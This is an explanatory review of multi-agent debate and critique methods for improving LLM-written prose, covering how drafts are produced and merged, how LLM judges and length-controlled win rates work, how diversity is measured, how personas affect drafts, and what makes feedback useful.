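# Multi-agent debate and critique for improving text written by language models

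## How a group of model agents drafts, criticises and merges a text

Multi-agent debate is a method for getting better text from large language models, which are programs that take in a prompt (instructions plus any material the task needs) and produce a reply. Several models draft a response to the same task separately, read or criticise one another's drafts, and revise. A decision-maker, usually another model, then picks one draft or writes a new text from all of them. Researchers first tried the method on arithmetic and quiz questions, where a program can check the answer. They later applied it to essays, stories, reports and public notices, where it is much harder to tell whether the extra work improved the result.

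Becker (2024), in *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, defines agents as prompted instances of a language model, so one model called three times with three sets of instructions counts as three agents. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a review of 141 studies, found that all the agents ran on a single model in 81.5% of the systems examined. The instructions can be very short. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), the critic's prompt is "Point out flaws, missing constraints, or alternative reasoning", plus a request for a corrected answer, and a few more sentences turn the same model into a judge. An agent typically retains nothing from earlier calls except what the surrounding software pastes into its next prompt, and it "reads" another agent's draft when the software copies that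 draft into the prompt.

Many systems described as "debate" involve less argument than the term suggests. *MADA-RL* (2026) uses it for parallel drafting followed by revision, and does not claim that the agents argue with or persuade one another. In their review, Motger and colleagues found no accepted definition. Some researchers require the agents to reach a common answer, some do not, and some put a judge in charge. The review includes any discussion in which two or more agents work on the same task and can oppose each other over several rounds, but excludes one-way feedback and a single model reflecting on its own work. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) distinguishes these approaches from an older kind of debate, in which models argue before a judge to help the judge oversee them.

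### Three drafts of a water notice

Suppose a water company has to shut off the supply to a few streets on Tuesday and wants a 200-word notice. Three agents each write a draft, one told to think as an engineer, one as a resident and one as an editor. Each draft makes ten points of about 20 words. Six points are common to all three drafts: the day and starting time, the streets affected, when the supply will return, the reason for the work, a telephone number, and when the water will be safe to drink. The other four points in each draft are unique to that draft.

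| Agent | Points that only this draft makes | When the water is safe to drink |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | Low pressure in nearby streets; air in the pipes; switching off boilers; keeping taps closed | After a laboratory clears a sample, expected at noon on Wednesday |
| Resident | Where to collect bottled water; help for people who cannot carry it; filling a bath to flush toilets; water for baby formula | Once the tap runs clear |
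| Editor | Time of the next update; translated versions; a web page with a map; how to claim for losses | When supply returns, at 6 p.m. on Tuesday |

The three drafts contain thirty points in total, of which eighteen are distinct (six shared, twelve unique). A 200-word notice has room for ten, so whoever produces the final version has to leave out eight points that at least one agent included. They also have to settle the question about drinking, on which the drafts disagree.

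### Who reads what, round by round

Let $N$ be the number of agents, $R$ the number of rounds in which they revise, $x$ the task, and $y_i^{(t)}$ the draft that agent $i$ holds after round $t$. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, use nearly the same notation for essays, stories and other open-ended writing. The basic procedure is then three lines long:

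$$y_i^{(0)} = M_i(x)$$

$$y_i^{(t)} = M_i\big(x,\; y_i^{(t-1)},\; P_i^{(t-1)}\big) \quad \text{for } t = 1, \dots, R$$

$$\hat{y} = D\big(x,\; y_1^{(R)}, \dots, y_N^{(R)}\big)$$

Here $M_i$ is the model running under agent $i$'s instructions, $P_i^{(t-1)}$ is whatever the software shows agent $i$ of the other agents' previous drafts, and $D$ is the decision-maker.

With $N = 3$ and $R = 2$, three agents write the notice: the engineer, the resident and the editor. In round 0, each receives only the task and writes a draft. In round 1, each receives all three round-0 drafts, including its own, and all three write again at the same time. Round 2 repeats this with the round-1 drafts, and the decision-maker then receives three notices, each in its third version. This takes $N(R+1) = 9$ drafts and one decision, or ten model calls for a notice that a single call could have produced. The five agents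 and two rounds that Nguyen and colleagues used require sixteen calls.

Systems differ mostly in what they put into $P_i$. Motger and colleagues report that 72.2% of systems connect every agent to every other, and 86.1% pass messages on word for word instead of summarising them. Agents write simultaneously in 47.0% of systems and one after another in 42.4%. When they take turns, the editor, writing last, would already have the engineer's new version, and whichever agent goes first may set the direction for the rest. It also matters whether an agent sees its own last draft. Wynn and colleagues include it in the prompt. The formula in Nguyen and colleagues lists only the task and the other agents' drafts, so an agent that followed it strictly would be writing a new text from those drafts more than revising its own.

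A larger change is to have agents write critiques before anyone revises. In the version described so far, agents criticise drafts only implicitly, as they revise. In other systems, each agent first writes a critique $c_{ij}$ of each other agent's draft, which makes six critiques a round for three agents. *PEAR* (2026) includes a template for this. The reviewing agent must locate the first incorrect step in a solution, correct only that step, and leave the field empty if it finds no error. The receiving agent must accept only claims that fix a real error, weighing logic and evidence and ignoring majority pressure. This suits a chain of reasoning, but a public notice has no "first incorrect step", so a critic of prose needs another way to identify where the problem is.

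*One Sentence, One Drama* (2026) describes a system for generating short video dramas in which three models review the same story draft in parallel. Each lists strengths to keep, gives six rubric scores, and names the faults that must be fixed, with the severity of each, the evidence for it, a suggested direction for the repair and the part of the story it applies to. The software merges the three lists and removes duplicates. A reviser then patches only the affected scenes, and the new version goes back to the reviewers, for at most three rounds. Because the system works on a single draft, it cannot choose among alternatives, but it also avoids having to reconcile three finished texts at the end.

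The decision-maker may also receive only the last drafts, as in the formula, or the entire exchange, or a summary of it. It can select one draft and return it unchanged, or merge the drafts into a new text. *CritiFusion* (2025), an image-generation system that uses debate to improve its text prompts, allows both: its judge "selects or synthesizes" the answer. For questions with one right answer, a group can vote. Motger and colleagues found that the agents settle the outcome collectively in 52.3% of systems and leave it to a judge in 39.1%. Voting does not work for prose, since no two of the three water notices will have identical wording. Nguyen and colleagues therefore had a judge, running on the same model as the agents, select the best final draft. Merging is rare. Only 3.3% of the systems in the review have an editor who refines or composes the final response, and much of what researchers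 know about merging comes from related methods such as Mixture-of-Agents, in which later models combine the independent answers of earlier ones.

### Why it might work

The case for all this machinery rests on four premises:

1. The drafts differ in ways that are useful to the reader.
2. Critics find real faults.
3. Writers repair those faults without adding new ones.
4. The decision-maker keeps the best of what it receives.

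Each step can fail even when the others work, as the example of the notice shows. If all three agents had written that the water is safe at 6 p.m., reading each other's drafts would not have brought up the laboratory test. When the drafts do disagree, a critic may still comment only on the tone of the opening sentence. If the critic catches the problem, the editor may add a sentence about the laboratory but leave "safe from 6 p.m." two paragraphs later, so that the notice contradicts itself. The decision-maker may also reject a correct draft in favour of one that reads more warmly.

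How much each premise matters depends on the design. If the decision-maker only selects a draft, the result can't be better than the best draft in the last round, so its quality depends on whether revision improved that draft and whether the decision-maker can recognise it. Merging can produce a text better than any of the drafts, such as a notice that combines the engineer's drinking advice, the resident's bottled-water points and the editor's update time. However, a merged text can also be worse than every draft that went into it.

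Discussion among models can make their answers worse, even where quality is easy to measure. Wynn and colleagues tested groups of agents on three sets of questions with known answers and found that agents frequently switched from correct answers to incorrect ones after reading other agents' responses.

### Where the method came from

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the immediate predecessor of these group methods, used only one model. The model wrote a draft, wrote feedback on it, and used the feedback to rewrite it, for up to four cycles, with the earlier drafts and feedback kept in the prompt. The gains depended heavily on the kind of task. With GPT-4, then among the strongest models available, the preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. These figures add up to 100%, so they are best read as a single comparison in which the refined reply won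 about three times in four. On school mathematics, the solve rate only rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the model's inability to tell whether anything was wrong; in 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. On a task that required a sentence to include up to 30 given concepts, GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45%. Missing concepts are easy to spot on a second reading.

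These numbers are encouraging for prose, but the comparison was with a single first draft, which takes far less computation to produce. The models are also several generations old, so the size of the gains is a poor guide to what a current model would gain from rereading its own work.

Two papers from May 2023 added more participants. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) used three agents and two rounds. Each agent saw the others' answers and was prompted to treat them as additional advice and update its own. Most of the tasks had checkable answers, but one called for short biographies, which was probably the earliest step from answers towards text. In the biographies, claims on which the agents disagreed tended to drop out over the rounds. This is useful in a biography, which can lose a doubtful date without much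 harm, but the water notice would fail its readers if its drinking advice disappeared because three agents gave three versions of it.

Liang, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* that once a model is confident in an answer, rereading it produces no new ideas. In their method, one debater states a view, another is instructed to disagree, and a judge that sees the whole history ends the debate or extracts an answer from it. They tested this on Chinese sentences that invite a wrong literal translation. The model on its own, even after reflecting, translated one military phrase as "Eat up an enemy division", while the debate arrived at "Eliminate an enemy division". Professional translators scored the results from 1 to 5. On ambiguous words, the average was 3.14 for GPT-3.5 alone, 3.43 with self-reflection and 3.78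 with debate, compared with 3.41 for GPT-4 alone. On ambiguities that the context could resolve, the same three GPT-3.5 conditions differed little, scoring 3.57, 3.63 and 3.67.

So the benefit appeared mainly where there was a specific trap and a dissenting agent could point it out. Liang and colleagues had picked sentences for their difficulty, which would also explain why Becker reached the opposite conclusion about translation a year later. Becker tested group discussion on summarising, translating, paraphrasing and question answering. The groups did better than a single model on complex reasoning but worse on translation, and longer discussions tended to drift away from what the task required.

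Only a minority of research on multi-agent debate deals with open-ended writing. The 141 studies that Motger and colleagues reviewed, published between 2023 and 2025, mostly cover general knowledge, mathematics and formal reasoning, where gains are easier to demonstrate. Creative and evaluative tasks have no answer key, so studies of them tend to rely on weaker measures. Nguyen and colleagues are among those who have since applied debate to writing, testing it on scientific ideas, argumentative essays, practical problem-solving and creative writing.

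### How to tell whether a text got better

When a task has no answer key, a person or a model has to judge the text. The rater can score it on each criterion in a rubric, such as coherence, creativity and fit to the task, or compare two texts and choose the better one. Human raters can do either, as the translators did for Liang and colleagues, but they are slow and expensive, and most recent studies use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to score or compare texts.

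Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, describe the standard ways to use a language model as a judge: comparing two answers, grading a single answer, and grading an answer against a reference solution. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) got a similar result for writing. Their judge matched the majority of three annotators in 81.0% of cases, while the annotators agreed among themselves in 79.0%. That test compared debated texts with single-model texts. When the same team asked people to compare the outputs of two debate methods, the most common verdict on quality was a tie. An agreement rate of 80% is good evidence that a model can judge large differences in quality, but weak evidence that it can judge small ones.

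LLM judges also have biases unrelated to quality. Zheng and colleagues gave their judges pairs of very similar answers and then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%, and most of the inconsistency favoured whichever answer came first. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only when the verdicts agree. Judges also tend to favour longer texts, which is a serious problem for a method that may end by combining three drafts. A problem specific to debate arises when the same model makes the decisions inside the system and evaluates the system, because the evaluation will then reward that model's own preferences. Nguyen and colleagues used a much larger model for scoring than for deciding, although the scoring model belonged to the same family as one of the two models under test.

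Results are usually reported as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a text to its rival. Against a fixed reference, 50% means parity. Win rates and rubric scores can suggest very different gaps in quality between the same texts. On argumentative essays by the model Gemma-3-12B, Nguyen and colleagues report average rubric scores of 82.1 for a single draft and 84.9 for ordinary debate, a gap of less than three points on what appears to be a 100-point scale. The corresponding win rates, averaged over matches against all the other methods in the study, were 5.3% and 62.1%. A win rate measures how often one text is preferred, not by how much, so a small but consistent advantage produces a large difference in win rate.

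Because length sways judges, many studies also report a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would have been if both texts had been equally long. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced it for a benchmark of 805 instructions on which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a reference model. They fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from three ingredients:

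$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{model} + \text{length difference} + \text{instruction}\big)$$

The first term captures how good the model is in general, and the third captures how well it handles instructions of varying difficulty. The second, the length term, grows with the gap in length but levels off when the gap is large. After fitting all three terms, they set the length term to zero and calculate the resulting win rate.

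Their demonstration compared GPT-4 Turbo with itself. When told to give as much detail as possible, the model beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time, and when told to be concise, it beat them 22.9% of the time. After the correction for length, the figures were 51.6% and 41.9%. The detailed answers lost nearly all of their advantage, but the concise ones still won less than half the time, either because the correction is incomplete or because they left out something the reader wanted. The correction also raised the rank correlation between the ranking of models and the one based on human votes on the Chatbot Arena website from 0.94 to 0.98.

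The length correction only partly solves the problem. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the length it was instructed to aim for changed. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that estimating how length affects a system's win rate requires both short and long answers from that system, a condition the benchmark does not check. A decision-maker that always merges three water notices into a text longer than the reference provides no short answers, so its length-controlled win rate is closer to a guess.

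## Giving the agents different perspectives

The agents' drafts can differ for three reasons. The simplest is random sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt produces a different draft on each call. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens. Drafts can also differ because the designer gives each agent its own role or way of thinking, as with the engineer, the resident and the editor in the water notice example, or because the agents run on different underlying models.

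Any of these can change the wording of a draft without changing its content. "Supply will return at 6 p.m." and "your taps should be running again by six" share hardly any words but tell the reader the same thing. The resident's point about where to collect bottled water is new content, and a decision-maker can use it only if some draft contains it. A measure that compares whole drafts mixes the two kinds of difference. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, separated them by having a model extract each separate opinion from a reply as a self-contained sentence, dropping remarks such as "I agree with your point", and then comparing only the opinions. Human annotators checked 398 samples and put the extraction's precision at 98.2%.

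### Counting the effective number of drafts

Many of these studies measure diversity with the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng adapted from ecology in *The Vendi Score* (2022). Ecologists calculate the "effective number" of species in a population, which depends on how evenly its members are divided among the species. A wood with 99 oaks and one birch has two species, but its effective number is only about 1.06. Drafts aren't divided into species, so the Vendi score uses the similarity between each pair of drafts instead.

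For text, the usual similarity comes from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with related meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. For $n$ drafts, the similarities fill an $n \times n$ table $K$ with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$ are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of the species' shares:

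$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

For two drafts with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. If $s = 0.8$, they are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is $\exp(0.095 + 0.230) \approx 1.38$. If $s = 0.2$, they are 0.6 and 0.4, and the score is $\exp(0.306 + 0.367) \approx 1.96$.

| Cosine similarity of two drafts | Eigenvalues | Effective number of drafts |
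| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.96 |
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |

The score rises more when nearly identical drafts become less similar than when drafts that already differ widely do. Going from identical drafts to a similarity of 0.8 adds 0.38 of a draft, while going from 0.2 to 0 adds only 0.04. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a taxonomy of diversity measures, gives the limits for any number of drafts $n$ as 1 when all are identical and $n$ when all are completely dissimilar.

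The Vendi scores below aren't comparable across studies that embed different things (whole replies in one, extracted opinions in another), because Friedman and Dieng leave the choice of similarity function to the user. They also recommend pairing the score with a measure of quality, since three irrelevant drafts can be very diverse. Embeddings can also miss small but important differences. Two water notices that match except that one declares the water safe on Tuesday evening and the other on Wednesday at noon would probably score close to 1, although that is the difference the reader most needs someone to notice. Xie, Han and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *RMoA* when they needed a rule for deciding that successive rounds of answers had stopped changing. On mathematics problems, accuracy was 80.2% when a model read the answers and judged whether key information had changed,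 and between 76.2% and 79.4% with rules based on embedding similarity.

### One strong model or several different ones

The two best-known experiments on mixing different models to get different drafts reached opposite conclusions. Both used Mixture-of-Agents, with a single model merging the independent answers at the end, and reported length-controlled win rates on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, gave the same decision-maker, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, either six answers from six models or six samples from one model. It scored 61.3% with the six models' answers and 56.7% with the single model's. With three answers the gap was smaller, 58.0% against 56.1%. With one answer to rewrite, it scored 47.8%. Sampling one model repeatedly was therefore enough to get most of the gain from one answer to six (8.9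 of 13.5 points), and mixing models added the other 4.6.

A year later Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, repeated the comparison with the same decision-maker. They got 59.1% for the mixture of six models and 65.7% for six samples from a single model, a method they call Self-MoA. The single model was WizardLM-2-8x22B, the strongest of the six on this benchmark. They note that Wang and colleagues did not name the model used for their single-model result, and conjecture that it was a weaker one.

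Another experiment in the original paper all but settles the matter. Wang and colleagues also tested each of the six models as the proposer, with Qwen1.5-110B-Chat merging:

| Model | Win rate alone (Li and colleagues) | Win rate as the only proposer (Wang and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WizardLM-2-8x22B | 53.1% | 63.8% |
| Qwen1.5-110B-Chat | 43.9% | 56.7% |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 36.6% | 53.3% |
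| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 60.6% |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 30.2% | 54.8% |
| dbrx-instruct | 25.4% | 55.1% |

Qwen1.5-110B-Chat scored 56.7%, exactly the single-model result that had lost to the mixture, so it was almost certainly the unnamed proposer. In the original paper's data, WizardLM scored 63.8%, above the mixture's 61.3%, and the other five models scored below the mixture. Both papers therefore found that a mixture of six models beats samples from a typical member and loses to samples from the best one. The mixture lost to the best model by 2.5 points in the original paper and by 6.6 in the other.

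This result is weaker evidence for using a single model than it first appears. Li and colleagues knew which model was strongest because they had its score on the benchmark they were about to use. Someone commissioning a public notice rarely has a ranking of models for public notices, and using a mixture somewhat reduces the risk of choosing badly. How well a model does alone also doesn't reliably predict how useful it will be in a mixture. LLaMA-3 did much worse than Qwen1.5-110B-Chat alone but was the better proposer. The 65.7% result also involved two models, since WizardLM wrote the drafts and Qwen merged them. When Li and colleagues had one model do both jobs, merging four samples of its own work, the gains were small. One version of Gemma-2-9B went from 76.7% to 78.5% and another from 72.4% to 75.0%.

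To find out how far diversity can make up for weaker drafts, Li and colleagues ran more than 200 experiments on three sets of questions with known answers, covering general knowledge, code and mathematics. They varied which models supplied the six drafts and at what temperature, measured diversity with the Vendi score and quality as the proposers' average accuracy, and fitted

$$\text{performance} = \alpha \cdot \text{quality} + \beta \cdot \text{diversity} + \gamma$$

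with quality and diversity both rescaled to units of one standard deviation. Both helped on all three sets, and quality always helped more: the coefficients were 2.6 against 1.8 for general knowledge, 4.5 against 1.4 for code and 4.7 against 2.8 for mathematics. The two together explained roughly 70% to 77% of the variation in performance. The difficulty is that they trade off, because the usual way to raise diversity is to bring in a model that is worse at the task.

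These coefficients probably understate how much diversity helps in writing, though this is a guess because nobody has run the equivalent regression on prose. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem gives the decision-maker nothing to use, but a clumsy notice from a weak model may still be the only draft that mentions help for people who can't carry water.

Mixing models did beat repeatedly sampling one model in a few cases. Li and colleagues combined the three question sets into one test, and each of three small models was best at a different part. Two of the thirteen mixtures they tried scored 59.9% and 60.0%, compared with 59.7% for six samples from the best all-round model. Using the best model for each part scored 62.7%, so mixing had no advantage once the designer knew which model suited which question. In another test, they first merged 30 samples from one model and then added drafts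 from a second. Accuracy rose by about 2% when the second model was equally strong and fell by more than 1.5% when it was about 5% weaker. But adding an equally strong model did not always help. When two models that scored 66.2% and 66.4% alone supplied three drafts each, the merged answers scored 70.7%, compared with 69.0% for six drafts from one of the models and 71.3% for six from the other.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) found that results also depended on the models' strength in actual debate. They tested teams of three small models on arithmetic, mathematics and quiz questions. Teams of three weak models reached 75.6% accuracy and teams of three strong ones reached 93.7%. Every mixed team fell between the two, in line with the strength of its members. Using models from more families brought no extra benefit.

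Another approach is to produce many drafts and keep only the most different ones. Xie and colleagues gave different roles to six agents running on the same model. They kept the draft least similar to the rest, then added two more, each time choosing the draft whose highest similarity to any draft already kept was lowest. This selection mainly saved money. Keeping all six drafts raised the total cost from about $122 to $207 but changed accuracy by less than a point on each of three question sets, up on one and down on two.

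### Debating the plan before writing

*Debate-to-Write* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of assigned perspectives in essay writing. The task was to refute a proposition such as "We should make all museums free of charge". A model first invents a pool of personas, each with a short description and a claim about the topic, and then picks three that should work well together. For the museum proposition, one trio was an employee who expects budget cuts, an art collector who dislikes crowds and a taxpayer who expects higher taxes. The three discuss the topic with a critic who takes the opposing side, over several rounds until they agree. The model then condenses the discussion into an outline, and a single writer turns the outline into an essay, so there are no finished texts to combine.

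Hu and colleagues tested this on 64 propositions with GPT-3.5, against a direct request for an essay, a plan-then-write prompt, and Americano, an earlier method that builds an essay from its argumentative parts. To measure the diversity of perspectives, they generated seven essays per proposition and had a model summarise each in at most five points. For every point, they found the most similar point in any of the other six essays, and then averaged:

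$$S = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_m} \max_{o'} \cos(o_{mi}, o')$$

Here $M$ is the number of essays, $o_{mi}$ is point $i$ of essay $m$, $n_m$ is the number of points in that essay, and $o'$ ranges over the points of the other essays. The table gives $S$ multiplied by 100, and lower values mean less overlap.

| Method | Preference score from an LLM judge | Overlap of perspectives |
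| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request | 3.63 | 73.77 |
| Plan, then write | 3.48 | 73.37 |
| Americano | 4.14 | 72.85 |
| Debated plan, no personas | 3.75 | 71.71 |
| Debated plan with personas | 3.91 | 70.71 |

Three human judges also ranked essays on 30 of the propositions. They placed the persona method first for overall quality 66.7% of the time, compared with 39.1% for plan-then-write and 36.8% for the direct request, with ties allowed. Its lead on persuasiveness was much smaller, at 51.7% compared with 48.3% for plan-then-write and 41.4% for the direct request.

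The debated plan clearly produced better essays than a direct request, but the personas account for only part of the improvement. Debate without personas achieved about two thirds of the reduction in overlap (2.06 of 3.06 points). The human judges never saw the version without personas, so the evidence that personas improved quality is a rise of 0.16 in a model's preference score. Americano, which has no personas, got a higher preference score than either version.

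The diversity measure is also narrower than "diverse perspectives" suggests. Hu and colleagues look at differences among several essays on one topic, written for different audiences, and not at the range of views within a single essay. Some of the difference is built in, because each run draws a new trio of personas and each persona already has a claim attached. In their example on internet voting, the personas changed the content largely because that content had been written into them. The three agents open with worries about elderly voters, privacy and the loss of paper ballots, and the final plan has exactly those three headings. The plan omits the critic's point that internet voting would help disabled people, although a persuasive essay would normally answer it.

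### Whether a persona changes content or only tone

Most personas in debate systems are vaguer than that, often just a job title or a character. Motger and colleagues found that designers usually assign personas by hand and rarely test them as a separate variable, which makes it hard to tell which kinds help. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested personas in isolation.

Sometimes a persona changes only the framing. A sample answer in *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) suggests Napa Valley, Big Sur and Monterey to influencers who want a day trip from San Francisco. These are common tourist destinations, but the answer adds that they have "great content potential". *What's the Difference?* (2025) compared 500 answers per prompt from a "conservative" persona with 500 from an "open" one. Some of the distinguishing phrases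 echoed the persona's description, but others introduced themes it did not contain, such as taking responsibility in one persona's answers and power dynamics in the other's.

Yao's experiment gives the best evidence that personas change the content of replies, because it compares the opinions extracted from them. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions from real users, with personas at five levels of detail, from none to a 150-word life story. A single sentence naming an occupation ("You are an elementary school teacher") produced most of the gain in diversity. Adding name, age, race, gender and location did not consistently help and made the opinions less diverse for three of the models. With the fullest personas, the models expressed fewer opinions per question (204 instead of 338), but when Yao compared equal numbers of opinions, those from the personas fell into 13% to 61% more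 categories. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 had a negligible effect, as did telling the models to consider diverse perspectives. Adding new personas helped more than describing the same ones at greater length. Between 59% and 82% of the opinion categories from one group of five personas did not appear in another group, compared with about 30% for random halves of the replies without personas.

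Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) found similar effects on ideas in *Breaking Homogeneity*. On open-ended chat questions, 50 replies from one model without personas had a Vendi score of 1.39, equivalent to fewer than one and a half distinct replies. Randomly chosen personas raised the score to 2.17, and personas evolved to differ as much as possible raised it to 2.81. Some of this increase could come from different wording rather than different ideas. But on a task that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the number of distinct categories per valid idea also rose, from 0.288 to 0.331 with random personas and 0.431 with evolved ones, while the usefulness score fell slightly, from 4.30 to 4.08. A prompt that encouraged creativity, without personas, raised the originality score from 10.79 to 17.15, compared with 13.61 for the evolved personas.

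The evidence against personas comes mainly from factual tasks. Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 small models with deliberately odd personas, including a Zen master who speaks in koans. In biographies of 40 computer scientists, 54.6% of the checkable claims by a single writer were correct, compared with 55.6% after debate without personas and 51.8% after debate with them. Three nearly identical personas did more harm than three very different ones, so variety did not cause the drop. The researchers call this a persona tax, because playing any character seems to use up capacity that a small model needs for the task. Making the personas more different also didn't change how often the agents disagreed in the first round on the question-answering tasks. The result is a weaker guide to current writing systems because the harm shrank as models got stronger, and the drop in the biographies was statistically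 significant under only one of the three judges.

The two sides tested different kinds of task. Questions of opinion and requests for ideas have many acceptable answers, and a role can steer the model towards ones it would otherwise skip. A date of birth has one correct answer, and giving the model the role of a Zen master adds no information about it. The water notice contains both kinds of content. An agent asked to think as a resident who can't carry heavy bottles may well suggest home delivery, but no persona can supply the time of the laboratory result unless the prompt contains it. This suggests choosing roles for the readers or concerns they represent, and putting the facts in every agent's prompt. Ferreira and colleagues did not test personas matched to the task, so their results don't rule out this approach.

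Agents can be assigned ways of thinking instead of characters, but the evidence on this approach conflicts. Nguyen and colleagues found that assigned ways of thinking kept drafts more varied during debate than subject-expert personas did. On Moon and colleagues' chat questions, different reasoning strategies produced less varied replies than random personas did (Vendi scores of 1.56 and 2.17). An important difference between the studies is that Moon and colleagues' personas never read one another's work. In Yao's experiment, detailed personas increased the number of opinion categories by 46% when each persona answered alone, but by only 15% when five of them held a group discussion.

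## Critique that improves a draft, and critique that does not

Different perspectives are of little use if what one agent knows never reaches another agent's text. In the water notice example, the engineer's draft mentions the laboratory test, while the editor's draft tells people that the water is safe at 6 p.m. on Tuesday. Suppose two critics read the editor's draft. The first writes:

> The notice tells people they can drink the water when supply returns at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, but the laboratory does not expect to clear a sample until noon on Wednesday. The notice should instead warn people not to drink tap water until the company confirms the result.

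The second writes:

> This is a clear and well-organised notice. It could be more engaging, so consider a warmer opening, and make sure that all the safety information is accurate.

An editor can act on a critique that names a real fault, locates it in the text and implies a repair, as the first one does. The second gives sound advice about safety, but that advice would apply equally to any notice and gives the editor no reason to doubt the 6 p.m. time.

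Agents also exchange scores and rival drafts, but neither replaces a critique. An accuracy score of 4 out of 10 shows that something is wrong but not what. The engineer's draft contains the right information, but the editor would have to notice that one of its ten points conflicts with the editor's own text and then work out which version is correct.

Research on feedback for student writing uses similar criteria. *FeedEval* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2026) rates feedback on whether it refers to particular parts of the essay, whether the student could act on it, and whether its diagnosis is accurate. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) adds priority, meaning that the feedback should address the most serious problem. This addition is useful because feedback can meet the other three criteria and still address only a minor problem,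 such as a misplaced comma.

Better critiques lead to better texts, at least with a weak writer. Chu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write eight pieces of feedback on each aspect of a student essay, and small models trained to rate feedback picked out the best and the worst. Qwen2-1.5B, a very small model, then revised essays using one or the other. Three education experts compared 300 pairs of revised essays and preferred the one based on the better feedback 70.3% of the time. GPT-5.1 agreed with the experts on which feedback was more helpful only 61.5% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the small trained rater, so a model that writes good feedback can't necessarily recognise it.

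### What models write when asked for feedback

*Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025) tested models' feedback on stories with deliberately planted faults. The researchers damaged each of 326 short stories in three ways, by swapping two consecutive sentences, by deleting a sentence, and by translating the story into German and back ten times. Eight models gave feedback on the damaged and original versions, with instructions to call the text perfect if they saw no problems. GPT-4 called about a quarter of the texts perfect, and 60% of those were damaged. Human raters found most of the feedback specific and most of the suggestions correct, but the models often commented on minor issues and missed the biggest one.

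All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably miss less. The raters also had trouble agreeing on what the biggest problem was. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, was 0.61 for whether feedback was specific but only 0.33 for whether it had identified the main problem.

Models also report faults that do not exist. In one story that Stahl and colleagues use as an example, a couple find a stray dog, advertise for its owner without success and keep the dog. An ordinary prompted model wrote that it was unclear why they would advertise if they meant to keep the dog, although the story explains this, and suggested improving a sentence that was already clear. Stahl and colleagues then trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to write feedback that was better prioritized, more specific and more actionable. Actionable suggestions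 did the most to make both human and model judges prefer a piece of feedback. Stahl and colleagues evaluated only the feedback and did not test whether it improved anyone's story.

### Detecting, criticising and repairing unfaithful sentences

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAMM-REFINE*, built a system whose prompts ask for all three properties of a usable critique. Its job is to correct summaries that contain claims the source document does not support, which researchers call unfaithful. It has three steps:

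1. **Detect.** The agents read the document and one sentence of the summary, and decide whether the document supports that sentence.
2. **Criticise.** For each unsupported sentence, an agent explains the error, quotes the words at fault and suggests a fix.
3. **Refine.** A model edits the summary to remove the errors, making as few changes as possible.

The agents were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or two copies of either, and they could discuss each step for up to ten rounds.

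Detecting errors was the hard part. When Wan and colleagues gave a single critic only sentences that people had marked as unfaithful, GPT-4o identified the same error as the human annotator in 95.1% of cases and Claude in 98.5%. When the critics depended on the system's own detection step, those figures fell to 67.1% and 68.3%, mainly because the system found no error in about 30% of cases. Madaan and colleagues had found the same problem in mathematics, where the model's feedback was nearly always that everything looked good.

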